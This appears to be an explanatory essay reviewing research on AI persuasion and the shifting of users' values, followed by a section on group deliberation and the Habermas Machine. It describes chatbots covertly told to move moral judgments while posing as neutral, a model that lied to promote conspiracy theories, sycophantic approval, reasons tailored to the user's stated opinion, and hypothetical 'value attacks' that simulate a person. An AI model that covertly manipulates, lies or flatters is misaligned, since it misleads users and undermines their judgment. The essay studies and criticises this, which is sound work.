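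Suppose the buyer's assistant gives Marta ten true facts in favour of selling and leaves out ten equally important facts against it. If she takes the list for a fair summary, this is manipulation on all three accounts. She can't see how the facts were selected, she falsely believes that the list is balanced, and the assistant would have produced such a list however strong the case against selling was. If she knew that the assistant worked for the buyer, the first two complaints would largely disappear. The third, Gorin's, would remain, although few people would call an openly partisan lawyer a manipulator.

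The buyer might say in defence that every adviser has to leave some facts out, but nothing forces an adviser to choose the facts most likely to make Marta sell. People use the same defence for nudges, which are small changes in how options appear that steer people's choices. The Encyclopedia answers it with the example of a passenger on a crowded train, who can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door.

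Gorin's account is the most useful of the three to someone reflecting, because it suggests she can ask about any argument what she would have heard if the claim had been false.

### Why being convinced may be no evidence

The answer determines how much Marta can learn from the fact that an argument convinced her. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities:

odds after = odds before × (chance of convincing her if the claim is right ÷ chance of convincing her if it is wrong)

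Suppose she starts out 50% confident that selling is right, or at odds of 1 to 1. If the assistant would convince her with probability 0.8 whether or not selling is right, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and she should stay at 50% however convinced she feels. If the assistant would convince her with probability 0.8 when selling is right but only 0.4 when it is wrong, the ratio is 2, and her odds should rise to 2 to 1, or about 67%. Scott Alexander's ratio was close to 1 when he read conspiracy theories and their rebuttals.

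She can still trust some persuasive people. A good mathematics teacher convinces nearly all her pupils, but she rarely tries to prove anything false, so their conviction is good evidence. The buyer's assistant would argue for selling whether or not it was the right choice, so being convinced by those arguments is weaker evidence.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured both chances for questions with known answers. People took a quiz of ten two-choice questions while chatting with a persuader, either the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person who earned money for succeeding. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random. The last two columns show the formula applied to the results.

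| Persuader | Followed towards right answers | Followed towards wrong answers | Ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 | 66% |
| Paid people | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 | 71% |

The model was more persuasive than human persuaders whether it argued for right or wrong answers, but its advantage was larger for wrong ones. Following the model was therefore slightly weaker evidence of being right than following a human. These figures include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway, and the quiz-takers knew that their partner might not be helpful. They also followed the model less as the quiz went on, which didn't happen with human persuaders. Nobody can calculate such figures for moral questions, because there is no list of correct answers to check against.

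The argument applies to Marta's feeling of being convinced, not to everything she hears. If the assistant mentions that a new law will soon ban her type of pig pen, she can look it up. If it is true, it counts as evidence no matter who told her, though she still has to ask what the assistant left out.

### Attacks on a reflection process

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor calls arguments that exploit quirks of the mind "unfairly persuasive". One example he imagines is a story like Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* that nearly everyone would find persuasive. A person could come across such an argument just by asking an AI adviser for arguments that persuade many people.

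Searching in this way can make Marta's judgment worthless as evidence even if she judges single arguments fairly well. Suppose a randomly chosen argument has a 20% chance of convincing her of a right claim and a 5% chance of convincing her of a wrong one. The adviser tries arguments on simulated copies of her and shows her one that worked. If each argument succeeds independently of the others, the results are as follows.

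| Arguments available | Chance that one works if the claim is right | Chance that one works if it is wrong | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 69% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99% | 50% |

With a hundred arguments to try, the adviser will almost certainly find a persuasive one for either conclusion. Marta could allow for this if she knew how many arguments had failed to persuade her copies, but she hears only the one that succeeded.

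Gloor calls the hostile form of manipulation a value attack, in which someone simulates a person's reflection environment in the hope of influencing what she concludes. He also worries that an assistant meant to be neutral could act on a mistaken view of a person's values and lead her astray, and he refers readers to Wei Dai for a fuller analysis. Assistants can also shift people's values without being instructed to persuade.

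Nobody can simulate Marta yet, so value attacks remain conjecture. Researchers have tested a weaker claim, that a chatbot told to change people's moral judgments can do so in a few minutes.

### A chatbot that moved moral ratings

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong et al., 2026) studied 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. The participants read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated each case from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the case again.

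In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the participant's rating. In the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight cases again.

The first rating alone determined which way the chatbot pushed. The chatbot argued for a more lenient view if the rating was above 5, for a stricter one if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. Its instructions described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and barred it from revealing the direction. It was to bring up points such as irreversible harm to make a case seem worse, and points such as the pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance of putting matters right to make it seem less bad.

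These points are all morally relevant. But the chatbot would stress the harm when talking to one participant and the excuses when talking to another, even though both were judging the same teacher. This is manipulation on Gorin's account, because the direction of the argument did not depend on the case.

| Type of round | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
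| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

On average, five minutes of conversation with a chatbot made strict raters half a point more lenient and lenient raters 1.25 points stricter. The chatbot had small and inconsistent effects on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved.

These changes could partly be regression to the mean. People who give an unusually high or low rating, partly by chance, tend to give a more moderate one next time. The chatbot also nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale. The average for the neutral rounds can't rule this out, because high ratings that fell and low ratings that rose would cancel each other.

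Teng and colleagues therefore divided the neutral rounds into those with first ratings above 5 and those below 5. Ratings in neither group changed significantly during the five minutes, whereas ratings in the persuasion rounds did. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, although the comparison for the lenient direction was only just significant (p = 0.045).

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the neutral-round ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts. In the rounds where the chatbot had argued for leniency, ratings didn't change significantly after the conversation. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, but if one set of ratings fell while the other stayed the same, the gap the chatbot had created shrank. Measuring how much of the gap remained would require comparing the total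 change since the first rating in both kinds of round.

The study also can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of extra thought. In the neutral rounds, participants talked about pets, not the case. In the persuasion rounds, they may have moderated their ratings partly because they had spent five minutes thinking about the case. A chatbot that discussed the case without taking a side would have helped distinguish the two effects, as would one that sometimes pushed participants toward more extreme ratings.

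Teng and colleagues say that participants remained unaware of the attempt to influence them. They infer this from participants finding the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, but a person can like a persuader and still notice the attempt. Some of the standardised effect sizes are also reported inconsistently (the largest effect at two weeks is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the results), so the average ratings are a better guide.

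"Moral values" is a strong term for what changed. The researchers chose cases that pilot participants had rated near the middle of the scale, and those participants were not very confident in their ratings. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could talk Marta out of her belief that cruelty is wrong.

### Larger experiments on persuasion

Much larger studies leave little doubt that AI systems can change people's opinions on purpose, though these studies mostly concern politics and facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people discussed a British policy question by text with either an AI system or a human, without being told which.

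Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, they did not become significantly more persuasive. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person.

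In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI system by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplied. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed-down version. Persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false.

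Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible explanations for why the number of claims matters. One is that a person who hears more claims is more likely to hear one that persuades her. If so, a chatbot that makes 37 claims is running a small version of the search through a hundred arguments, but it tries the claims on Marta herself instead of on the copies.

The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the research, doesn't allow the release of most of the conversations, partly because someone could use transcripts labeled with their results to train more persuasive models. An attacker with such a model would have a crude substitute for simulating his victims.

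Most of the effect had faded when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. These results support the view that the danger is overstated, and so does the setting, in which paid volunteers typically gave a stranger 14 minutes of their attention. But the fading helps Marta only if she hasn't already acted, and she can't undo the sale of the farm if she signs the contract that evening.

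### When AI persuasion corrects mistakes

People can also use this persuasive power to correct false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a language model argue for or against it. In the first experiment, they used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to lie. Belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it.

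An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false, so the model gained no clear advantage on average from arguing for the truth. It did produce large changes more often when it argued against a theory. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved at least 40 points in the direction argued, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour. However, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative.

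The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After the model had promoted a theory, participants had a second conversation in which they learned that the model had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when it argued in favour. Being persuaded by this version is therefore better evidence for its conclusion than being persuaded by one that is free to lie. The 4.6-point rise resembles the effect of the buyer's list of true facts, since only about 6% of the claims this version made in favour of the theories were clearly false.

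Marta could benefit from this kind of correction if she wrongly believed that pigs feel no pain, and she could check the correction against other sources. But checking facts can't settle how much that pain matters compared with her grandmother's Sunday lunch. On that question, it matters more who instructed the assistant and whether it would have argued for the same answer even if the reasons had favored the opposite one.

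## AI assistants that shift values without being told to

The buyer's assistant had instructions to make Marta sell the farm. Suppose she then asks an ordinary AI assistant, with no such instructions, what she should weigh before deciding. The assistant lists some considerations and asks a few questions without recommending anything, but it can still affect what she decides.

For one thing, the assistant has to select which considerations to mention. Suppose eight considerations bear on the sale, four on each side, and each one she has in mind shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 toward its side. With all eight in mind, she would be at 50%. If the assistant accurately lists five of them, without recommending anything, and three favour selling, her odds become 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If an equally accurate list of five has three against selling, she ends up at 40%.

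The assistant also has to describe the sale somehow, perhaps as "giving up the farm your grandfather built" or as "freeing yourself to finish your studies". It may then spend four replies on Marta's career and one on her grandmother. Marta may pick up its wording and tell her family that evening that she is "choosing her own path". *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites research suggesting that people's attitudes tend to follow what they have said or written. If so, adopting the assistant's words could change what she thinks as well as how she explains it.

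### Whether advice can be neutral

Developers could give the assistant a rule to keep it neutral, but the obvious rules all have problems.

| Rule | Problem |
|---|---|
| Recommend nothing | The assistant still chooses which considerations to mention |
| Give both sides equal space | A weak case looks as good as a strong one |
| Give each consideration the space it deserves | Marta is asking because she doesn't know how much each one matters |
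| Only ask questions | A question about her grandmother and a question about the pigs lead in different directions |
| Follow the user's own framing | Any mistake in the framing goes unchallenged |

The last rule is less modest than it looks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that a reply can seem neutral and still amount to agreement. If Marta writes that her grandmother is trying to manipulate her and asks how to respond, an assistant that only suggests responses has accepted the accusation.

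An assistant could also count as neutral if Marta ends up with the values she would have reached without it. But under that definition, a neutral assistant couldn't help her notice something she had missed if noticing it would change her values.

No adviser can be neutral between all possible values, but an assistant can still be fair to particular views. If its summary of the reasons satisfies both well-informed people who would sell the farm and those who would keep it, Marta has little to complain about. Several summaries might pass this test. Choosing among them is a judgment call in Gloor's sense, but a tilt that developers could have found and removed is a pitfall.

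Human advisers also choose what to present and how to frame it, as Marta's vegetarian teaching assistant did. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how far an AI assistant shifts people's values, and in which direction.

### A conversation that favoured personal values

Rahman and colleagues recruited 200 American adults for a session with three rounds. In each round, participants read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote some advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In every request, the asker's interests conflicted with other people's. One person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city their partner liked. Another, aged 23, did most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability and had just signed a tenancy agreement for a home two hours away.

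In the second round, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers told all three models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or advocate any value. The other 50 participants instead read a fixed text of about 350 words, which the researchers had made by combining the same three models' answers. The text only restated considerations already in the request. Nobody used AI in the first or third round.

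The questionnaire describes people with various goals and asks participants to rate how similar they are to each, on a scale from 1 to 6. The score is the average rating for personal values, such as success, power and independence, minus the average for social values, such as caring for others, security and tradition. The table shows how much this score rose between the first and second rounds, compared with the group that read the fixed text.

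| Assistant | Shift towards personal values | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

An effect size of 0.5 would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 69th percentile. But the third round took only about six minutes, and by the end of it the differences from the comparison group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, which is consistent with no effect. Participants temporarily rated success and power more highly, while their ratings for concern for others changed little.

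Both groups read text written by AI, so the experiment measures what a conversation adds to reading it. Any shift in values caused by the text alone would appear in both groups and cancel out. The experiment also can't show which part of the conversation mattered. Participants who talked to a model spent about four minutes longer on the round, had to put their own thoughts into words, and could encounter considerations that the request didn't mention.

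Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models' own leanings caused the shift. Earlier studies found that commercial models tend to express the values of Western, educated and rich societies, which give more weight to autonomy and achievement. The three models did move people in almost the same direction. However, the researchers analysed the conversations for shared wording and overall meaning and didn't measure how much attention each model gave to either side, so this explanation remains a guess. Alternatively, participants may have begun to side with someone after spending ten minutes on their problem, which in these cases often meant putting that person's own plans first.

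Participants were unlikely to notice any of this. Their opinions of the assistant did not predict whose values shifted. Their advice shared more words with their own conversation than with someone else's with the same model about the same request, though seldom more than one or two in a row.

The researchers didn't score whether the advice became more favourable to the writer's own interests. The third round used a new request, so they also couldn't tell whether participants would have returned to their earlier view of the request they had discussed.

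### Advice that follows the user's opinion

Every conversation in that experiment opened with the same neutral question, so that participants wouldn't reveal which answer they preferred. Outside experiments, users often reveal their preference. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when they do.

The experiment used 48,000 scripted conversations with two versions of Gemini, one of Claude and one of GPT. The scripts came from 200 dilemmas without an obvious answer, each with one reason for an action and one reason against it. Half were everyday dilemmas, and half were ones that AI agents might face. Another AI model scored each recommendation from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). On a sample that people also scored, its scores exactly matched theirs 86% of the time.

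The experiment is a large invariance test, since Tennant and colleagues mostly changed things that shouldn't affect the answer.

| What changed | Effect on the model's judgment |
|---|---|
| The user talked about the weather | No reliable change |
| The two reasons came in the opposite order | Reversed in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model |
| The two reasons came in two messages instead of one | Reversed in 10–24% of cases |
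| The user stated an opinion | Moved towards the user by 2–6.5% of the scale on average, in three of the four models |

Order had a reliable effect only when the reasons came in separate messages, and the models then gave more weight to the later one. So if Marta mentions the pigs first and her grandmother a message later, she may get different advice than if she reversed them. Order affects people too, so its effects on Marta and on the assistant could add up or partly cancel. The researchers ran each conversation only once, so some of the reversals may be random variation between runs, though random variation wouldn't consistently favour the later reason.

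To test the effect of the user's opinion, the researchers had the model ask what the user thought, and the user replied that they should or should not take the action. The average shift was small, but in individual cases it reached 1.5 points, or 75% of the scale. Claude showed no significant shift, which is only partly a strength because it also responded least when the user raised a new consideration that mattered.

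Tennant and colleagues use the term moral deliberative sycophancy for a model's tendency to fit its reasons, and not just its verdict, to the user's moral view. Suppose Marta says she thinks she should go on eating her grandmother's pork, and the assistant gives her a thoughtful argument about family ties. If she had said she should refuse it, the assistant would have given her an equally thoughtful argument about suffering. Each reply would look well reasoned on its own, so she would have to see both to notice the problem. This resembles Dana's rationalization about the $20, except that the assistant comes up with excuses to suit the user's motive.

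The evidence that models adjust their reasons is weaker than the evidence that they adjust their verdicts, which the percentages above measure. To study the reasons, the researchers had an AI model flag language that seemed meant to justify the user's view, such as wording that would let the user go ahead with a "clear conscience". It flagged more of this language after users had stated an opinion, especially in the next reply. This result is suggestive, but it depends on how one AI model classified excuses.

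It is also sometimes fine for an assistant to take the user's opinion into account. In a real dilemma, Marta's opinion is evidence of what she could live with, and a good friend would consider it. That is a reason for the assistant to mention her opinion openly, but it doesn't justify producing better arguments for whichever side she named.

The simulated users followed a script and had no opinions to change, so these conversations show nothing about how the advice affects people.

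### Hearing that one was right

In the final version of their paper, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied both models and people. They first measured how often 11 models approve of what users say they have done or plan to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than human advisers did. On Reddit posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

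They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read either an approving or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a model in a live chat. The researchers set up one version of the model to approve about as readily as commercial models do, and another to approve less readily. The table compares people who got the approving version with people who got the other one.

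| Experiment | Felt more "in the right" by | Less willing to repair the relationship by |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 43% | 21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% | 10% |

Repairing the relationship meant things like apologising or changing one's own behaviour. In the live chat, the differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues also found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This may be one way approval makes people less willing to apologise.

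Every group received advice, so the approving replies may have made people more sure of themselves, the critical replies may have made them less sure, or both. The researchers also measured what people said they would do, not what they did. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some people who felt more justified may have been justified.

The approval is a problem either way by the process standard. If a model sides with half of the people whom everyone else thinks are in the wrong, its approval gives Marta little reason to believe she is in the right. She is still unlikely to discount it, because participants rated the approving replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

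People start their moral reflection from judgments that aren't themselves values, such as the belief that they behaved well in a quarrel. A person who is sure she treated her grandmother fairly may adopt a principle that fits this belief.

### How often people hand over moral judgments

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in real use. They ran automated classifiers over 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, at the time.

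Anthropic calls a value judgment distorted if it is inauthentic, meaning that it doesn't fit the values the person really holds. For example, someone thinking of leaving a job might talk to Claude and begin to put titles and pay ahead of the creative fulfilment they actually value.

A transcript seldom shows what a person really values. The researchers therefore measured the potential for distortion, which exists when a user hands moral judgments over to the assistant, so that its values could replace the user's own. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates:

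| Potential for value judgment distortion | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion about values but stays in charge | about 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks it to judge right and wrong, for example whether she is a good person | about 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgment to it | about 1 in 2,100 |

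In the moderate and severe cases, the assistant most often judged someone's character, such as by calling a user's partner toxic or manipulative. Users nearly always asked for these judgments and rarely objected to them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

These figures don't measure harm. Sharma and colleagues compare the assistant to a doctor, who also has great influence over a patient and may use it well. If Claude tells a woman that her partner's threats are abusive, it may be telling her what her own values imply.

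The researchers looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user expressing regret. They found none for value judgments in the 1.5 million conversations, but they warn that it may still have happened. The user would have to notice the change and mention it in the same conversation, and someone whose values have changed is unlikely to regret it. The researchers did find signs of actual distortion in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated. Users gave those conversations a thumbs-up less often than average, but they gave conversations with only the potential for distortion a thumbs-up more often than average.

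The rates are rough because the classifier passed only a loose test. When the researchers checked it, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but the scale has only four levels. In the sample rated by users, all three kinds of potential distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say whether the assistant had changed, its users had changed, or different users were leaving ratings.

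The measure also misses some kinds of influence. An assistant that offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment gets the lowest rating, "none". The thinking partner in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues fits that description, but its users' values still shifted.

A moral realist could object to Sharma and colleagues' definition of distortion. They hold that each person must discover their own values. Suppose Ivor asks an assistant whether he must kill strangers at random, and he gives up the idea simply because the assistant tells him it is wrong. Under their definition, this could be a distortion because he gave up a value he really held, even though it is a great improvement if values are judged by their truth.

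### Small effects and many conversations

The finding that approval makes people surer of themselves is the best supported of these, because it appeared in three preregistered experiments. The shift towards personal values was found in only one study and disappeared within minutes, which could suggest that assistants have little lasting effect on people's values.

However, a brief shift matters if the person decides while it lasts. People often consult an assistant just before deciding something, and Marta could sign the contract with the chat still open.

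Nobody has tested whether short-lived shifts add up. If 1% of a 0.4-point shift remained after each conversation, the remainders from a hundred conversations would add up to 0.4 points, but an experiment with 50 people per group couldn't detect the 0.004 points left by one. There may be no remainder, but Rahman and colleagues mention a half-hour exercise, designed to make people care more about others, whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later.

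Defenders of AI assistants can also say that friends flatter people and slant their advice too. The second experiment by Cheng and colleagues partly supports them, since an approving reply had the same effect whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI system. An assistant's flattery is then no worse than the same flattery from a friend. It is unclear whether friends flatter as often. The models approved far more often than the human advisers, but those were Reddit users and professional advice columnists, who may well be blunter than friends. A friend may also know Marta's grandmother and be able to tell Marta that her story leaves something out.

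The comparison with friends is weakest when many people use similar assistants. Suppose 1,000 people have opinions on a question that follow a bell curve, with half of them in favour. Each talks to a friend who moves their opinion by 0.4 standard deviations, and half of the friends push each way. About 500 people are still in favour. If everyone instead uses an assistant that pushes them towards being in favour by the same amount, about 655 are in favour, even though no one's opinion has moved further than it did with a friend.

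Real assistants may not work like this. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did shift people in the same direction, but Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' rankings of values, or the advice they wrote, became more alike. Flattery also works against uniformity because it affirms the opinion each user already holds. For example, two neighbours quarrelling over a fence could each be told they are right.

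Because so many people use these systems, even rare problems affect many users. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 1 in 2,100, about 48,000 of those would have severe potential for value judgment distortion. But a developer who finds a tilt can correct it for every user at once, whereas nobody can correct the tilts of everyone's friends at once. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it hasn't disappeared.

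If Marta doubts one friend's advice, she can ask another friend whose life has given them different prejudices. Asking a second AI assistant might protect her from a bias peculiar to the first, but not from a bias they share.

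## Reflection in groups

Marta could discuss the farm with other people instead of a second assistant. They may know things she doesn't and notice excuses she has let pass. But a group can end up with a worse view than its members would have reached separately, even if nobody reasons badly.

### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

In the summer of 2005, 63 people in Colorado met in ten groups, mostly of six, to discuss a treaty on global warming, affirmative action by employers, and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie report in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) that the liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within the groups became more alike, while the gap between the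 two cities grew.

Psychologists call this pattern group polarization and have found it in many other experiments since the 1960s. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) adds that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike, so the participants weren't just posturing in front of their neighbours. If these questions have correct answers, at most one city can have moved closer to them.

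One reason discussion can make a group's views more extreme is that its members start with a skewed pool of arguments. Suppose twelve equally strong arguments bear on whether to ban factory farming, six on each side, and each one shifts a person's odds by a factor of 1.5. Marta's vegetarian society has six members, and each knows two arguments for a ban and one against, which leaves each member 60% confident that a ban is right. Together they know all six arguments for a ban but only two against. After they share these arguments, their odds rise to 1.5⁴ to 1, or about 84% confidence. A farmers' club with the opposite mixture falls to 16%. If the two groups had met together, they would have heard all twelve arguments and ended at 50%.

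The people in this example mistakenly treat the arguments that came up as a fair sample of those that exist, though none of them gives any argument too much weight.

Another cause is social comparison. Marta may think of herself as unusually concerned about animals, then discover that everyone else in the society is at least as concerned. To keep her status, she adopts a stronger view, though she has learned nothing new about pigs. The anonymous statements don't rule this out, because people can come to believe what they first said to impress others.

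Discussion can also favour one side even when the members start out with different views. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. The juries systematically awarded more money than their median member had favoured before the discussion. The paper attributes this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that gives arguments for higher awards an advantage. Moral discussion may have similar asymmetries. In a group deciding how much to give to charity, for example, someone who argues for giving less may sound mean, however good her reasons are.

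Becoming more extreme isn't always a mistake. If six people reached the same view independently, learning this gives each of them some reason to be more confident. Abolitionists also met in like-minded groups, where they could develop arguments that most of their neighbours would have shouted down. But Sunstein (2009) warns that such groups can breed violent movements when they separate themselves from outsiders. So it matters whether members still hear from people who disagree, and whether they ask what those people would have said.

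### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin has spent decades running discussions meant to avoid these problems. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public fills in a confidential questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, talks in mixed groups with trained moderators, and fills in the questionnaire again.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) analyses the best-known example, "America in One Room", which brought together more than 500 registered American voters for a weekend. Before the event, 26 of 49 policy proposals sharply divided Republicans from Democrats. The parties moved closer together on 22 of those 26, and the movement was statistically significant on 19 (Stanford News, 2021).

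The researchers selected the 26 proposals because the parties were far apart on them, so regression to the mean could explain some of the movement. It probably explains only a small part, because the researchers also surveyed 844 voters who stayed at home, and those voters' opinions changed little.

Several differences in design could explain why people's views moved closer together during this weekend and further apart in the Colorado discussions. The voters met people from the other party, who raised arguments that a like-minded group would have lacked and could describe how a policy would affect them. The briefing materials could supply arguments that nobody raised, and moderators could keep a few members from dominating. The confidential questionnaire reduced the pressure to conform, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the anonymous statements in Colorado became more extreme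 too. The mixture of people and arguments is the most plausible cause. To test this, researchers could give like-minded groups the same briefing and moderators and see whether they still polarize.

The changes of opinion don't seem to have lasted. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants eventually returned to their old views, though they were more likely to take part in civic life. Dislike of the other side may be easier to reduce permanently. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, cite later work by Fishkin and others that found a persistent reduction.

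Members of a group can also come to agree more without getting closer to the truth. A balanced discussion of slavery in 1837 would have given Calhoun half the time, and a compromise with him would have been a step backwards for the abolitionists. Whoever writes the briefing must judge which positions deserve a place in it, and that judgment can affect what a mixed group concludes as much as the choice of members does.

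### When majorities contradict themselves

A group can also go wrong when it adds up its members' opinions. Suppose Marta, her brother and her aunt have to decide together whether to sell the farm. They agree to sell if two claims are both true, and otherwise to keep it:

- **p**: The pigs on the farm suffer badly.
- **q**: If the pigs suffer badly, that matters more than keeping the farm in the family.

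| | p | q | p and q, so sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | yes | yes | yes |
| Her brother | yes | no | no |
| Her aunt | no | yes | no |
| Majority | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Even if each member of a group of three is consistent, the group can accept two claims by majority vote and reject what follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The family might try to avoid the contradiction by voting on one question at a time and letting earlier decisions bind later ones. The political theorist Christian List calls this a "priority-to-the-past" process. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) shows when the result depends on the order of the questions, as it does in the family's case.

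| Order of questions | First vote | Second vote | What the family must then conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, sale | accept p | accept q | sell the farm |
| sale, p, q | keep the farm | accept p | reject q |
| sale, q, p | keep the farm | accept q | reject p |

There are six possible orders. The family sells the farm in the two that leave the sale until last, and keeps it in the other four. The order can also determine the family's official reason for keeping the farm. In the second row, the family concludes that tradition matters more than suffering, and in the third, that the pigs are fine.

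Here the order decides the result even though nobody changes their mind. This differs from the path dependence Marta faced when choosing which article to read first, where the order could change what she believed.

In the published version of his paper (2004), List proves that a decision process of this kind is path-dependent exactly when the person or group deciding violates certain requirements of rationality. The family's majority violates them by accepting p and q but not their consequence. A person can in principle correct such a lapse, but List also proves that under some conditions a group can't avoid path dependence.

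He adds that path dependence lets members manipulate the outcome. If Marta chairs the meeting, she can get the sale by having the family vote on the two claims first. Her brother can block it by voting against p even though he believes it. The family's record then misstates what its members think about the pigs.

The family could prevent the contradiction by accepting or rejecting a claim only when more than two thirds of its members agree. If more than two thirds accept p and more than two thirds accept q, then more than one third accept both, so fewer than two thirds can reject the sale. But the family is split two to one on every question, so under this rule it would decide nothing and keep the farm by default.

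The problem arises only when no majority shares the same view of all three questions, so discussion can sometimes remove it. If Marta persuaded her aunt that the pigs suffer, the two of them would agree on all three and could outvote her brother without contradicting themselves.

### The Habermas Machine

A mediator could instead look for a complete statement that everyone can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI system to do this. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. In their experiments, groups of about five people in the United Kingdom considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The participants never spoke to one another directly. The procedure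 went as follows:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, to decide which statements to show. The participants then ranked those themselves.
4. Each person wrote a critique of the winning statement, and the system used the critiques to produce revised statements for another vote.

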